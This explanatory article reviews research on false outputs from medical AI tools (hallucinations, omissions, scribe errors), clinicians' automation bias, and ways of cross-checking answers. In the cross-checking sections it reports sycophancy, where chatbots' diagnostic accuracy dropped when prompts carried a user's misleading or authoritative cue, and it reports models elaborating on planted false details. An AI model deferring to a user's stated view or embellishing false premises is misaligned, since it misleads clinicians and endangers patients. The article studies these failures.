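# What clinicians do after an AI system gives them false information: cross-checking, asking colleagues, carrying on or stopping use

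## What is an AI hallucination in medicine, and where does a doctor meet one?

In medicine, an AI hallucination is a plausible statement by an AI system that is made up or has no support in the medical evidence or the patient's record. The term mostly applies to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Doctors now use LLMs to answer clinical questions, summarise long patient records, and draft notes and letters. One common product, the AI scribe, listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits and signs.

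Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The figures on use are based on 1,342 of them. Of these, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The Association's headline figure of 81% counts "any awareness or use" and so includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common application was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Physicians also used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), for billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%), to summarize charts (28%) and to draft replies to patients' messages (19%). All of these figures are self-reported, and the question covered AI in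 general, so some of the tools behind the 72% may not be LLMs.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

An LLM produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes which tokens are likely to follow the text so far, adds one and repeats. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models*, point out that factual accuracy is not the goal of this process. The output is accurate only to the extent that likely wording is also true, and where the training text is sparse, flawed or out of date, the model still produces something that sounds right. Because the same process produces true and false sentences, grammar and tone give the reader little help in telling them apart. Asking the same question twice can also produce noticeably different answers.

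In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that letting a model search for sources before it answers and prompting it to reason step by step could each lower hallucination rates, but neither brought them near zero. Developers have since replaced the tested models with stronger ones, so the specific rates are dated.

### Hallucinations, omissions and other false outputs

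Kim and colleagues define a medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". They distinguish it from hallucination in general in two ways. It arises in specialised tasks, such as diagnosing or reading laboratory results, where a mistake can directly affect a patient's care. It also tends to use correct clinical vocabulary and a seemingly coherent argument, which makes it hard to recognise without expert scrutiny.

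This definition is broad, covering outdated guidelines and faulty reasoning as well as invented drugs. The breadth is a drawback for a doctor checking an output, because different errors have different signs. It is more useful to reserve "hallucination" for fabricated or unsupported statements and to use "false outputs" for the whole class, which also includes omissions and outdated or misapplied facts.

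*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, describes a small and fairly typical hallucination. One AI-written summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but the reason given in the summary, though plausible, was wrong. A clinician who checked the full record found that the dose was raised because the patient was tolerating 500 mg of metformin, and that the repeat blood test of diabetes control had not yet been done.

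An omission leaves out something the reader needed. Suppose a patient's record documents a severe penicillin allergy, and a summary lists the patient's conditions and current drugs correctly but leaves out the allergy. Every sentence in the summary is true, but a doctor who relies on it may prescribe amoxicillin, a penicillin. Omissions are harder to suspect than hallucinations because there is no false statement to notice.

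Other false outputs apply a real fact to the wrong patient. In a test case that Kim and colleagues reproduce, the model recommends tetracycline for suspected Lyme disease in a woman 28 weeks pregnant. Tetracycline is a real antibiotic, but doctors generally avoid it in pregnancy, when amoxicillin is a safe and effective alternative.

Hallucinations in the narrow sense may be a minority of the errors AI systems make. In the simulated-record study, the clinician raters found 11 inaccuracies or other errors in the AI-written summaries and labelled only the metformin sentence a hallucination.

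### Four places where doctors meet false outputs

The most obvious place for a doctor to meet a hallucination is in the answer to a clinical question, such as one about a dose, an interaction or the next investigation to order. The falsehood can originate with the model, as in the invented drug "Penmerol" that Kim and colleagues use as an illustration, or in the question itself. In an experiment described in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, researchers at the New York health system planted a fake medical detail in patient scenarios. The chatbots routinely elaborated on it, confidently explaining conditions and treatments that do not exist, though a one-line warning in the prompt significantly reduced these errors. A doctor can check such an answer against a current guideline, a drug reference or the manufacturer's label.

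Drafted notes and letters are different, because the facts they should contain come from a conversation, which a doctor can't look up in a guideline. On slides for the National Academies, a clinician described a clear decision to stop a patient's tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The AI scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus". A doctor can check a draft against their memory of the consultation, check it against the recording or transcript if the practice keeps one, or ask the patient. They can also check a letter or a reply to a patient's message against the patient's record.

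Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tried to count these errors. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were UK primary care recordings with actors as patients, US clinic encounters and scenarios the researchers wrote. AI models then searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and a panel of other AI reviewers discarded every candidate error it could defensibly refute. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the three products recorded a physical examination for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the doctor says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has an examination section describing the rash. Two clinicians reviewed samples of the findings blind and upheld 32 of 33.

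The scribes behind the 31.3% figure had no access to patient records, which would have filled in names and dates in many real deployments. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The standard of review affects the rate far more. When Fox and colleagues kept the model and the evidence fixed and changed only the instruction to the reviewer, the share of candidate errors that the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Notes written by physicians also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same encounters.

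Record summaries condense months or years of notes into a page or so. To check one, a doctor has to read the record itself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Checking would be faster if each statement came with its provenance, meaning the document, author and date it came from, or a note that the model inferred it. With provenance attached, the metformin sentence would have taken seconds to check.

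A recent error rate for summaries comes from a tool in hospital use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives a secondhand account of a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, that Bodanki and colleagues posted on medRxiv in August 2026. The team, which includes Mount Sinai's chief AI officer, Girish Nadkarni, evaluated a summariser built into the Epic electronic health record across a seven-hospital system. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 single statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated.

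The "twelve percent" in the headline is the share of statements the detector flagged as false, not the share of summaries. An average summary held about 60 statements, so the detector flagged roughly seven per summary, but the percentage doesn't show how those were spread across patients or how many could have affected care. The detector's accuracy is also uncertain. Its validation against physicians covered only five summaries, with 295 statements, and the two agreed on 96.95%. The remaining 3% is a quarter of the rate being measured. The true rate would be nearer 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm and nearer 15% if every one was a missed error, before any allowance for the small sample. These results suggest that false statements were common in the summaries, but they don't settle the exact rate.

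The same evaluation found that the tool drew on a mean of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient, which could lead to omissions. A good selection of notes might carry most of what matters, and hospital notes repeat one another a great deal, so Yesil Science goes too far in calling this cherry-picking. Still, a fact that appears only in an unread note cannot reach the summary. Some tools exclude certain notes by design. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes the 2023 version of Epic's summariser that UC San Diego Health used. It took in only discharge summaries and the notes of emergency and outpatient physicians, and its input and output together could not exceed 8,192 tokens.

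The record is not always a reliable standard to check against either, because AI systems now write parts of it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-generated text, including speculative diagnoses, to hospital records that predate LLMs, then had LLMs summarise them. Some of the unsupported diagnoses appeared in the summaries, still worded as possibilities, and standard quality metrics did not detect them. A larger study that Nadkarni co-led, covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI repeats lies*, tested nine leading LLMs on material that included real discharge summaries with a single fake recommendation added. Several models treated the falsehoods as genuine medical guidance.

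The last of the four places is the literature references that often accompany an answer. A model can cite a trial that nobody ran, and Kim and colleagues give the example of a phase III cancer trial with "90% efficacy". A doctor can search a bibliographic database such as PubMed to find out within a minute or so whether an article exists, but somebody has to read it to know whether it supports the claim. Many tools now link to their sources, which makes both checks quicker, but Roustan and Bastardot warn that such features do not guarantee an answer free of hallucinations.

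### What can happen after a false output

In the tacrolimus note, the AI system's output is "Continue tacrolimus". If the doctor reading the draft becomes suspicious, they can verify it. Verification is any act that tests whether an output is true before someone relies on it. Cross-checking is verification against a source other than the AI system, such as a guideline, a drug reference or the patient's record. Peer consultation is asking a colleague or specialist about the doubtful output, or about the clinical question behind it. The doctor then corrects the output, discards it or lets it stand. Afterwards they may change how they use the tool, perhaps by reading every drug line twice or by stopping use altogether. Finally, they may report the error to others, such as the hospital or the vendor. Roustan and Bastardot recommend a formal reporting programme so that individual doctors learn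 where a model tends to fail and the institution can see which errors recur.

A doctor can stop at any step in this sequence, but most of the other steps depend on suspicion, because a doctor who doesn't suspect an error will go no further unless they routinely check every output. Experiments with planted errors measure how often clinicians notice that something is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and so miss its errors or act on them. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health that raised concerns about this bias. Across 100 general medicine admissions, resident doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-drafted hospital summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet the senior physicians who reviewed them flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Together, these findings suggest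 misplaced trust, though light editing alone could mean that the drafts were good.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. A doctor who stops using a scribe because of the tacrolimus note would be showing algorithm aversion if their own typed notes contained more mistakes than the scribe's. Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool for each task only as far as its accuracy on that task warrants. If a scribe records the patient's history reliably but records medication poorly, the doctor might skim the history and check every drug, dose and instruction against what they decided during the appointment.

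## How often do clinicians fail to notice that an output is false?

Surveys of how clinicians respond to false outputs cover only the errors clinicians noticed. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of the 56 who used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, 36 (64%) said they had come across an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety. The other 20 would have given the same answer whether they had never received such an error or had accepted one without noticing it.

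Some of the users may have missed errors because they did not check every output closely. They said they verified a mean of 70% of outputs line by line, which leaves about 30% with a lighter check or none. Those who trusted AI output more to be accurate also tended to check a smaller share of it. This gives them fewer chances to find an error, and they may report none for that reason.

Other ways of counting also miss errors that clinicians don't notice. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes said they find errors in 10–30% of their documentation, but that range excludes any errors they signed without noticing.

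*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a safety pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months. The evaluation relied on the errors that physicians identified in 356 of those notes.

To count the errors that clinicians miss, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant them. They add a false statement to an AI draft or recommendation, or delete a true one, and record whether the clinician corrects the error or acts on it.

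### How many errors clinicians catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave physicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, most of the physicians missed critical mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) puts the catch rate in this experiment at about a quarter to a third for both objective errors and omissions. Once a physician approves a reply, it goes to the patient, who may be the only person left to catch a mistake.

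Junior clinicians caught even less in an experiment that *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that, in simulated encounters, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and that 13% of them detected none. The clinicians also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

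Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, ran a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews of medical summaries. Unaided clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, the highest detection rate in the three experiments. The experiments used different tasks, errors and clinicians, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the range from 16% to 50%. In all three, clinicians missed about half of the errors or more.

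*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, tested whether physicians act on errors in AI output. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources or both. The 22 physicians in the control group could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

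The control group scored a mean of 84.9%, and the group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the group with flawed recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

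These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were correct. If the three altered cases accounted for the whole 14-point drop, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial is small, though, and its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the results include 44. Diagnostic accuracy also only indirectly measures whether physicians noticed an error, since a physician can doubt a recommendation without having a better diagnosis.

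Every participant in the trial had 20 hours of AI-literacy training, and a substantial automation bias remained. Ashoo concludes that the training made no difference to this bias, but the trial can't show that because it had no untrained group for comparison.

### What makes a clinician suspicious

A clinician who already knows the right answer can notice that the AI system's answer conflicts with it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) let 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries make this comparison. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians recorded their own answer, then saw the answer of an LLM system that searched guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers did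 not plant the system's errors, and the invitation did not disclose that some answers would be wrong.

In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and then saw a wrong one. They kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%). In the other 17, they gave up a correct answer they had just written down, even though they could see that the two answers differed.

Doctors can't use their prior knowledge to spot a false output that repeats their own mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample with help from an AI system. When the system's figure matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, the agreement reinforced the error. The system was not an LLM, but the same could happen when a doctor with a wrong diagnosis in mind asks a chatbot and it gives the same diagnosis.

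Clinicians can also become suspicious when a text contradicts itself. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), physicians consistently flagged clinical notes with subtle inconsistencies that LLMs often overlooked. One note recommended treatment that did not fit earlier findings about the patient's circulation. The scribe's "Continue tacrolimus" would stand out if the note also described the patient's serious side effects, but it would look routine if the scribe had left those out too.

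Doctors may also question a claim because it is unfamiliar, especially when it has no clear source. Sun and Sun (2026), in a reflective case study, argue that clinicians may perceive a hallucination when a model makes a confident claim whose source and evidential status are unclear. Such a claim may well be true, so a doctor who relies on this kind of suspicion can end up checking a correct but unfamiliar statement and missing a false one that sounds familiar.

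### What lowers suspicion

The review article *For the record* reports one of the more encouraging figures on human review, which cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Older speech-recognition software can mishear a word and produce a sentence that makes no sense, which a reader may catch even while skimming. An LLM's fluent mistakes rarely stand out in this way, so reviewers may be much worse at catching them. Testing this properly would require showing clinicians the same error in both fluent and clumsy wording.

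References can lower suspicion even when the doctor reads them. In the dermatology experiment, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that none of the cited passages supported a wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did. No passage could have supported a wrong answer, but a passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing evidence for the specific claim. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that contained the evidence.

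The 92% and 35% figures are based on very few decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing and unconvincing references at random. Harder questions may have left physicians less sure of their own answers and more easily persuaded by a passage. There was also no group that saw the system's answers without references. When the physician was wrong and the system was right, physicians were also more likely to switch if they judged a passage supportive, adopting the correct answer in 77% of decisions, against 34% if they did not. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after physicians saw the system's answers and references, with the danger concentrated in cases where the system is wrong but the reference looks right.

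*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Adding visual explanations to the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

Evidence on time pressure is less consistent. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, names time pressure and high workload as conditions that encourage automation bias. It also notes that clinicians may review output less carefully to gain the savings in effort that these tools are supposed to provide. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated tumour percentages with AI support, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they overturned a correct judgement after wrong advice. This happened about as often under time pressure, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger. By contrast, in the research on pathologists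 whose own mistakes the AI system repeated, time pressure weakened the harmful effect. Both findings concern the reading of tissue samples. A rushed doctor with a long draft note may also not read every line.

### Do clinicians stop looking when errors are rare?

A doctor who has checked fifty drafts in a row and found no errors has gained little from checking, and may only glance at the next one. This is plausible, but testing it directly would require giving similar clinicians the same tool with different error rates, which none of the experiments above did.

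The nearest evidence comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a crossover trial of an AI system for lung pathology. The system's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (2.3%). Twelve observations, equivalent to 10% of the wrong predictions, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. These figures don't suggest that participants largely stopped watching for errors. But the trial had no comparison group with a higher error rate, and people may pay closer attention than usual when they know they are in a trial.

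Even if doctors become less vigilant, a more accurate tool can still let fewer errors through. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and doctors catch half of them, leaving 50. If a better tool makes only 50 errors and doctors still catch half, 25 remain. If they catch only one in five, 40 remain, and the total returns to 50 only if they catch none. At the one-in-five rate, patients are somewhat safer than before, but the doctors' review catches 10 errors instead of 50, and a hospital that assumes the old catch rate will underestimate how many errors remain.

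### Are omissions harder to notice than fabrications?

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that a reader checking a summary for omissions has no fixed set of claims to verify. The reader has to go through the record, decide which facts matter, and check whether the summary contains each one. The 5,000 hospital admissions in their dataset contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission.

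LLMs that review other models' notes also miss omissions more often than added or altered statements. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for such a reviewer, using pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the designs scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note, though it still missed most omissions.

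It is much less certain that human reviewers share this weakness. In the patient-message experiment, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This may be partly because the messages were short. A physician can remember a short exchange and notice that the reply ignores a question, which is far harder with hundreds of sentences of hospital notes. The argument that clinicians miss more omissions than fabrications is therefore based mainly on the fact that finding omissions takes more work, and confirming it would require direct comparisons in long records.

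Omissions are a serious problem even if clinicians catch them at the same rate as hallucinations, because omissions are often more common. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of scribe notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Lin and colleagues report that clinicians in a study by Kahl and colleagues flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 AI-generated chart summaries. Williams and colleagues found a smaller gap in GPT-4 summaries of emergency department visits, with omissions in 47% and hallucinations in 42%.

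Clinicians may also recognise many omissions that they would not find unaided. Lin and colleagues built a tool that identifies important sentences missing from a summary, and showed its suggestions for 25 admissions to two board-certified clinicians. On average, at least one of the two confirmed 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary. The clinicians who reviewed the 147 chart summaries had flagged about 0.3 per summary. This is not a before-and-after comparison, because the summaries and standards differed, and accepting either clinician's vote raises the first figure. Still, the first figure is roughly eighteen times the second, so ordinary review probably leaves many omissions uncounted.

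### Does experience protect?

Knowledge of the subject seems to help clinicians notice false outputs. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially susceptible to incorrect AI recommendations. Specialists have more prior knowledge to check a wrong answer against, which may explain the result. Similarly, in the NYU Langone pilot, senior physicians flagged inaccuracies in AI drafts that residents had edited only lightly. However, the senior physicians were also second reviewers, and a second reader may find more errors regardless of seniority.

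Experience does not fully protect clinicians from accepting false outputs. Of the 46 physicians in the dermatology experiment, 43 had finished their residency and 20 had at least ten years of practice after it. As a group, they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the decisions where the system was wrong. The 15.8% catch rate among junior clinicians does not measure how much seniority helps, and Ashoo cautions against applying it to experienced physicians.

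The evidence that experience helps doctors notice false outputs is strongest for expertise in the question at hand, rather than years in practice or training in AI. An experienced family doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's cancer treatment may be about as likely as a non-specialist to miss an error.

### How far do these findings apply in practice?

Experiments can make doctors look worse than they are at work, because participants have only a written case and no memory of talking with the patient. The physicians in the dermatology experiment were also told not to consult colleagues or textbooks. In practice, doctors do correct substantive errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 real encounters and found that clinicians most often edited orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%), and less often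 language style (7.2%). Some of these edits corrected factual discrepancies, while others added detail or condensed the text. The figures cover only the changes clinicians made, so they don't show how often clinicians missed an error.

Other features of the experiments make doctors look better at noticing errors than they would be in practice. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, with no other patients waiting. Memory of a consultation also fades, and may be weaker when the doctor did not write the note. AHRQ describes a "generation effect", in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. A doctor who signs a day's drafts in the evening may therefore remember less of each visit than one who typed the notes along the way.

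Error rates in the experiments also differ from those in practice. Half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial were wrong, far more than a doctor would normally meet in answers to clinical questions. However, the census of three commercial scribes found at least one error in 31% of notes. Many of the errors that doctors meet are small, and in the UK survey 52% of the general practitioners who used scribes considered them insignificant or minor. The planted-error experiments do not show whether frequent small corrections keep a doctor alert or use up the attention needed to catch a rare dangerous error.

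The trial and the hallucination experiment used GPT-4o, and the dermatology experiment used Llama-4 Scout. Both are weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Better models may make fewer errors, but the errors that remain could be easier or harder to spot.

For these reasons, a hospital should not treat the catch rates as estimates for its own wards. The rates are most relevant where the doctor has little independent knowledge to check the output against. For example, a night doctor reading an AI summary of a patient they have never met can't check it from memory and may have no time to open the record.

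## How does cross-checking work, and which checks are independent of the model?

A doctor can check an AI answer against what they already know, open the source it cites, look the claim up in a guideline or drug reference, compare it with the patient's record, question the same model again, or ask a different one. In two interview studies, doctors said which of these checks they use.

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week. Twelve described comparing AI answers with standard reference sources, and nine described judging them from their own medical knowledge. Six checked the sources the AI system gave, six questioned the system further, and four discarded an answer if a contradiction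 persisted. These counts show how many trainees mentioned each check, not how often they did it.

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* (Super, Bawa and Asan, 2026) reports interviews with eight Dutch and seven US primary care physicians, conducted between February and June 2025. The physicians said they relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread the output, challenged the model with more questions, and looked at its references. All of them had already used an LLM at work, and about a third had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so they may be more aware of hallucinations than most doctors.

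### What makes a check independent

A check helps only to the extent that its errors can differ from the model's. Suppose a manufacturer has lowered the recommended dose of a drug, but an LLM still gives the old dose because most of its training text predates the change. A doctor who asks the same model again will probably get the same answer. A doctor who learned the old dose at medical school will find that answer plausible. The current label gives the new dose because it doesn't depend on the outdated text the model was trained on.

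In this example, the label is independent of the model's error, but the doctor's memory is not, even though it is a human's. Independence also depends on the type of error. For example, the same label can't be used to check whether an AI scribe recorded the dose the doctor chose during the consultation.

Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, argue that verification must be independent of the system's "own fluency or confidence". They want clinicians to examine what went into the system, the evidence behind the output, what the output leaves out, and whether it fits the patient's history and examination.

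### Judging plausibility from one's own knowledge

Checking an AI's answer against what they already know takes a doctor seconds, so they can do it for every output. This catches answers that conflict with something the doctor knows, such as a dose ten times too high. One Dutch physician told Super and colleagues that you have to "use your own gut" to separate a suitable answer from a very weird one.

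This check is limited by the doctor's own knowledge. One German trainee said that to notice a wrong answer, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". Dreher and colleagues also report a more cautious rule, which is to ask the AI only about things you can judge for yourself. A doctor who follows this rule loses much of the tool's value, because the trainees most often used AI to look for possible diagnoses in unclear cases.

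The trainees typically formed their own view before consulting the LLM. Their first judgement was therefore independent of the model, but they could still abandon it, as some physicians in the dermatology experiment did.

Nine trainees used AI to confirm an assessment they had already made. One of them described "a false sense of security" when the AI system comes up with the same idea. Agreement is stronger evidence if the model reached the diagnosis from the findings alone than if the doctor typed "I think this is X" into the prompt. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a misleading cue in the prompt lowered the diagnostic accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude by 8 to 14.5 percentage points, and an authoritative cue lowered it by 19 to 32.5 points. A doctor who wants a second opinion from an LLM should therefore leave their own diagnosis out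 of the prompt.

Rereading is a version of the same check, and it works best when the doctor already knows what the text should say. One US physician always rereads messages that ChatGPT has polished, because the rewording sometimes accidentally changes the meaning. He can catch this because he knows what he meant. Rereading is less useful for an unfamiliar clinical answer, because if the answer is false but consistent, it will seem just as plausible the second time.

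### Opening the cited source

To check a reference properly, a doctor has to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is current and applies to the patient. The first check catches invented references, which the German trainees named as a typical form of hallucination. The second catches real articles that the answer misrepresents.

Both problems were common in early models. According to *Black Box Warning*, only 13.7% of the references that GPT-3.5 produced for radiology questions were both authentic and relevant. The article also describes a test on real infectious disease cases in which even GPT-3.5's correct advice often came with misrepresented evidence. A claim with a bad reference is therefore unverified but not necessarily false, and the doctor has to check it elsewhere.

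GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and many tools now search a collection of documents before they answer. OpenEvidence, for example, draws on medical journals and professional societies. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed 54 clinicians at a large US academic hospital in August and September 2025 for *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, and found that 28 used OpenEvidence and four used ChatGPT. Searching first should make invented references rarer, but someone still has to read the cited article to check the answer.

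Some doctors check only the name of the source. A Dutch physician said he uses Perplexity, an AI search tool, because it lists its sources, and that he becomes suspicious of an answer when he sees a site he considers unreliable. This quick check can reveal a weak source but not a wrong claim attributed to a respected journal.

Even a careful reading of a cited article is only partly independent of the model, because the model selected the article, even though it didn't write it. If the answer cites one trial in favour of a drug and omits three later trials against it, the doctor can confirm that the citation is accurate and still reach the wrong conclusion.

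### Consulting a guideline or drug reference

Here the doctor chooses the source instead of relying on the model's selection. One German trainee said, "I still have to validate it with a source I know and trust." The trainees named sources including the guidelines of the German college of general practitioners, official drug information and Amboss, a medical reference platform.

The doctor first has to reduce the answer to a specific claim that can be checked against a reference, such as "this drug is safe in the third trimester". They then look up the drug and compare the dose, the type of patient and the date of the advice. This check can expose outdated recommendations, invented drugs and advice that is correct only in another country. Dutch physicians told Super and colleagues that much of LLMs' training data follows American standards, so they had to ask for Dutch standards explicitly.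 An accurate, well-sourced answer based on an American guideline may still be wrong for a patient in Utrecht, and the doctor would discover this only by checking the Dutch guideline.

A reference work covers patients in general, so it can't confirm a diagnosis for one patient. Another Dutch physician described a very sick 60-year-old woman whose illness he could not explain. With her consent, he consulted an LLM, which suggested a rare systemic disease. He looked the disease up in his guidebook and concluded that the suggestion was right. A guidebook can show that a disease exists and that its description fits the patient, but other diseases may also fit, and only further tests can rule them out.

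The reference also has to be separate from the AI tool. Amboss was one of the sources the German trainees checked against, and its built-in AI feature was one of the tools they used most. According to one trainee, this feature draws only on Amboss's own material. A doctor who checks its answer in Amboss can find out that the AI feature misread an article, but not that the article itself is wrong or out of date. The trainees also often used the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results. A doctor who searches Google to check a ChatGPT answer and reads only the summary is checking one model's answer against another's.

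Sun and Sun (2026), in *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To*, describe a case that required a drug reference. One of them, a senior general practitioner in Shenzhen with more than thirty years of experience, documented three months of using an AI assistant built into his hospital's office software. During one consultation, he was looking for a medicine to relieve cold-like symptoms in a teenager with G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder in which certain drugs can cause red blood cells to break down.

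The assistant first gave a cautious recommendation. It then described one drug inconsistently, as "not recommended" in one place and "generally safe" in another. Its references varied in quality and were mostly public web pages. The doctor treated the answer as a starting point and checked trusted drug references.

The contradiction gave the doctor a clear reason to check, but he couldn't tell from it which statement was right, since both came from the same model. For a patient with a condition that makes ordinary drugs dangerous, it is safer to look up every drug, whether or not the answer seems doubtful.

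### Comparing with the patient's record

The doctor has to check statements about a particular patient, such as a test result or a previous diagnosis, against the patient's record. Sun and Sun's other case shows why this check can take a lot of work even when the AI system is right.

A hospital patient had a complex illness, and new results were still arriving. The AI assistant ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder that causes blood clots, as the most likely diagnosis, with acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, second. After a team discussion and advice from an outside specialist, the doctors settled on transverse myelitis and treated the patient with corticosteroids.

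Later, after the doctor had uploaded more of the patient's records, the assistant gave a confident justification that included the phrase "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1", meaning a bright area on an MRI scan where the thoracic spine meets the lumbar spine. The doctor did not recall seeing this in the radiology reports. It looked like a typical hallucination because it was specific and plausible and happened to support the diagnosis. He searched the record and found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

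So the phrase had a basis in the record, but the assistant had not shown which document it came from or when it was written. Without this information, the doctor had to search the record to tell whether the finding was real or invented. A true statement can therefore take as long to check as a false one, though an invented phrase might have taken even longer, because a doctor can stop searching once they find the wording but has to go through every document to be sure it isn't there.

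Finding the phrase showed that a neurologist had written something similar, but it did not confirm what the scan showed, because a consultation note can contain an interpretation of a scan as well as the reported findings. To confirm the scan result, a doctor would need the radiology report or the images. Sun and Sun warn that an AI summary can give an interpretive note the same weight as a formal report, and they propose linking each claim to its source and labelling the type of document.

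The patient's record is independent of the model only if no AI system wrote the relevant part. Suppose a doctor signs an AI scribe's note that wrongly says "Continue tacrolimus". Three months later, an AI summary says the patient takes tacrolimus, and another doctor checks it against the record. The two match because the summary repeats the scribe's mistake. The pharmacy's dispensing history or the patient could reveal the error, since neither depends on the note.

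The patient's record may not yet contain the facts needed to check a new note. In that case, a recording of the consultation is the strongest check on what someone said, although it will also include anything the patient got wrong.

### Asking the same model again

Six of the German trainees questioned the AI system about its own answers. This is convenient because the conversation is already open, but it is the least independent check. A doctor can repeat the question, ask "Are you sure?" or argue with the answer, and each method has a different weakness.

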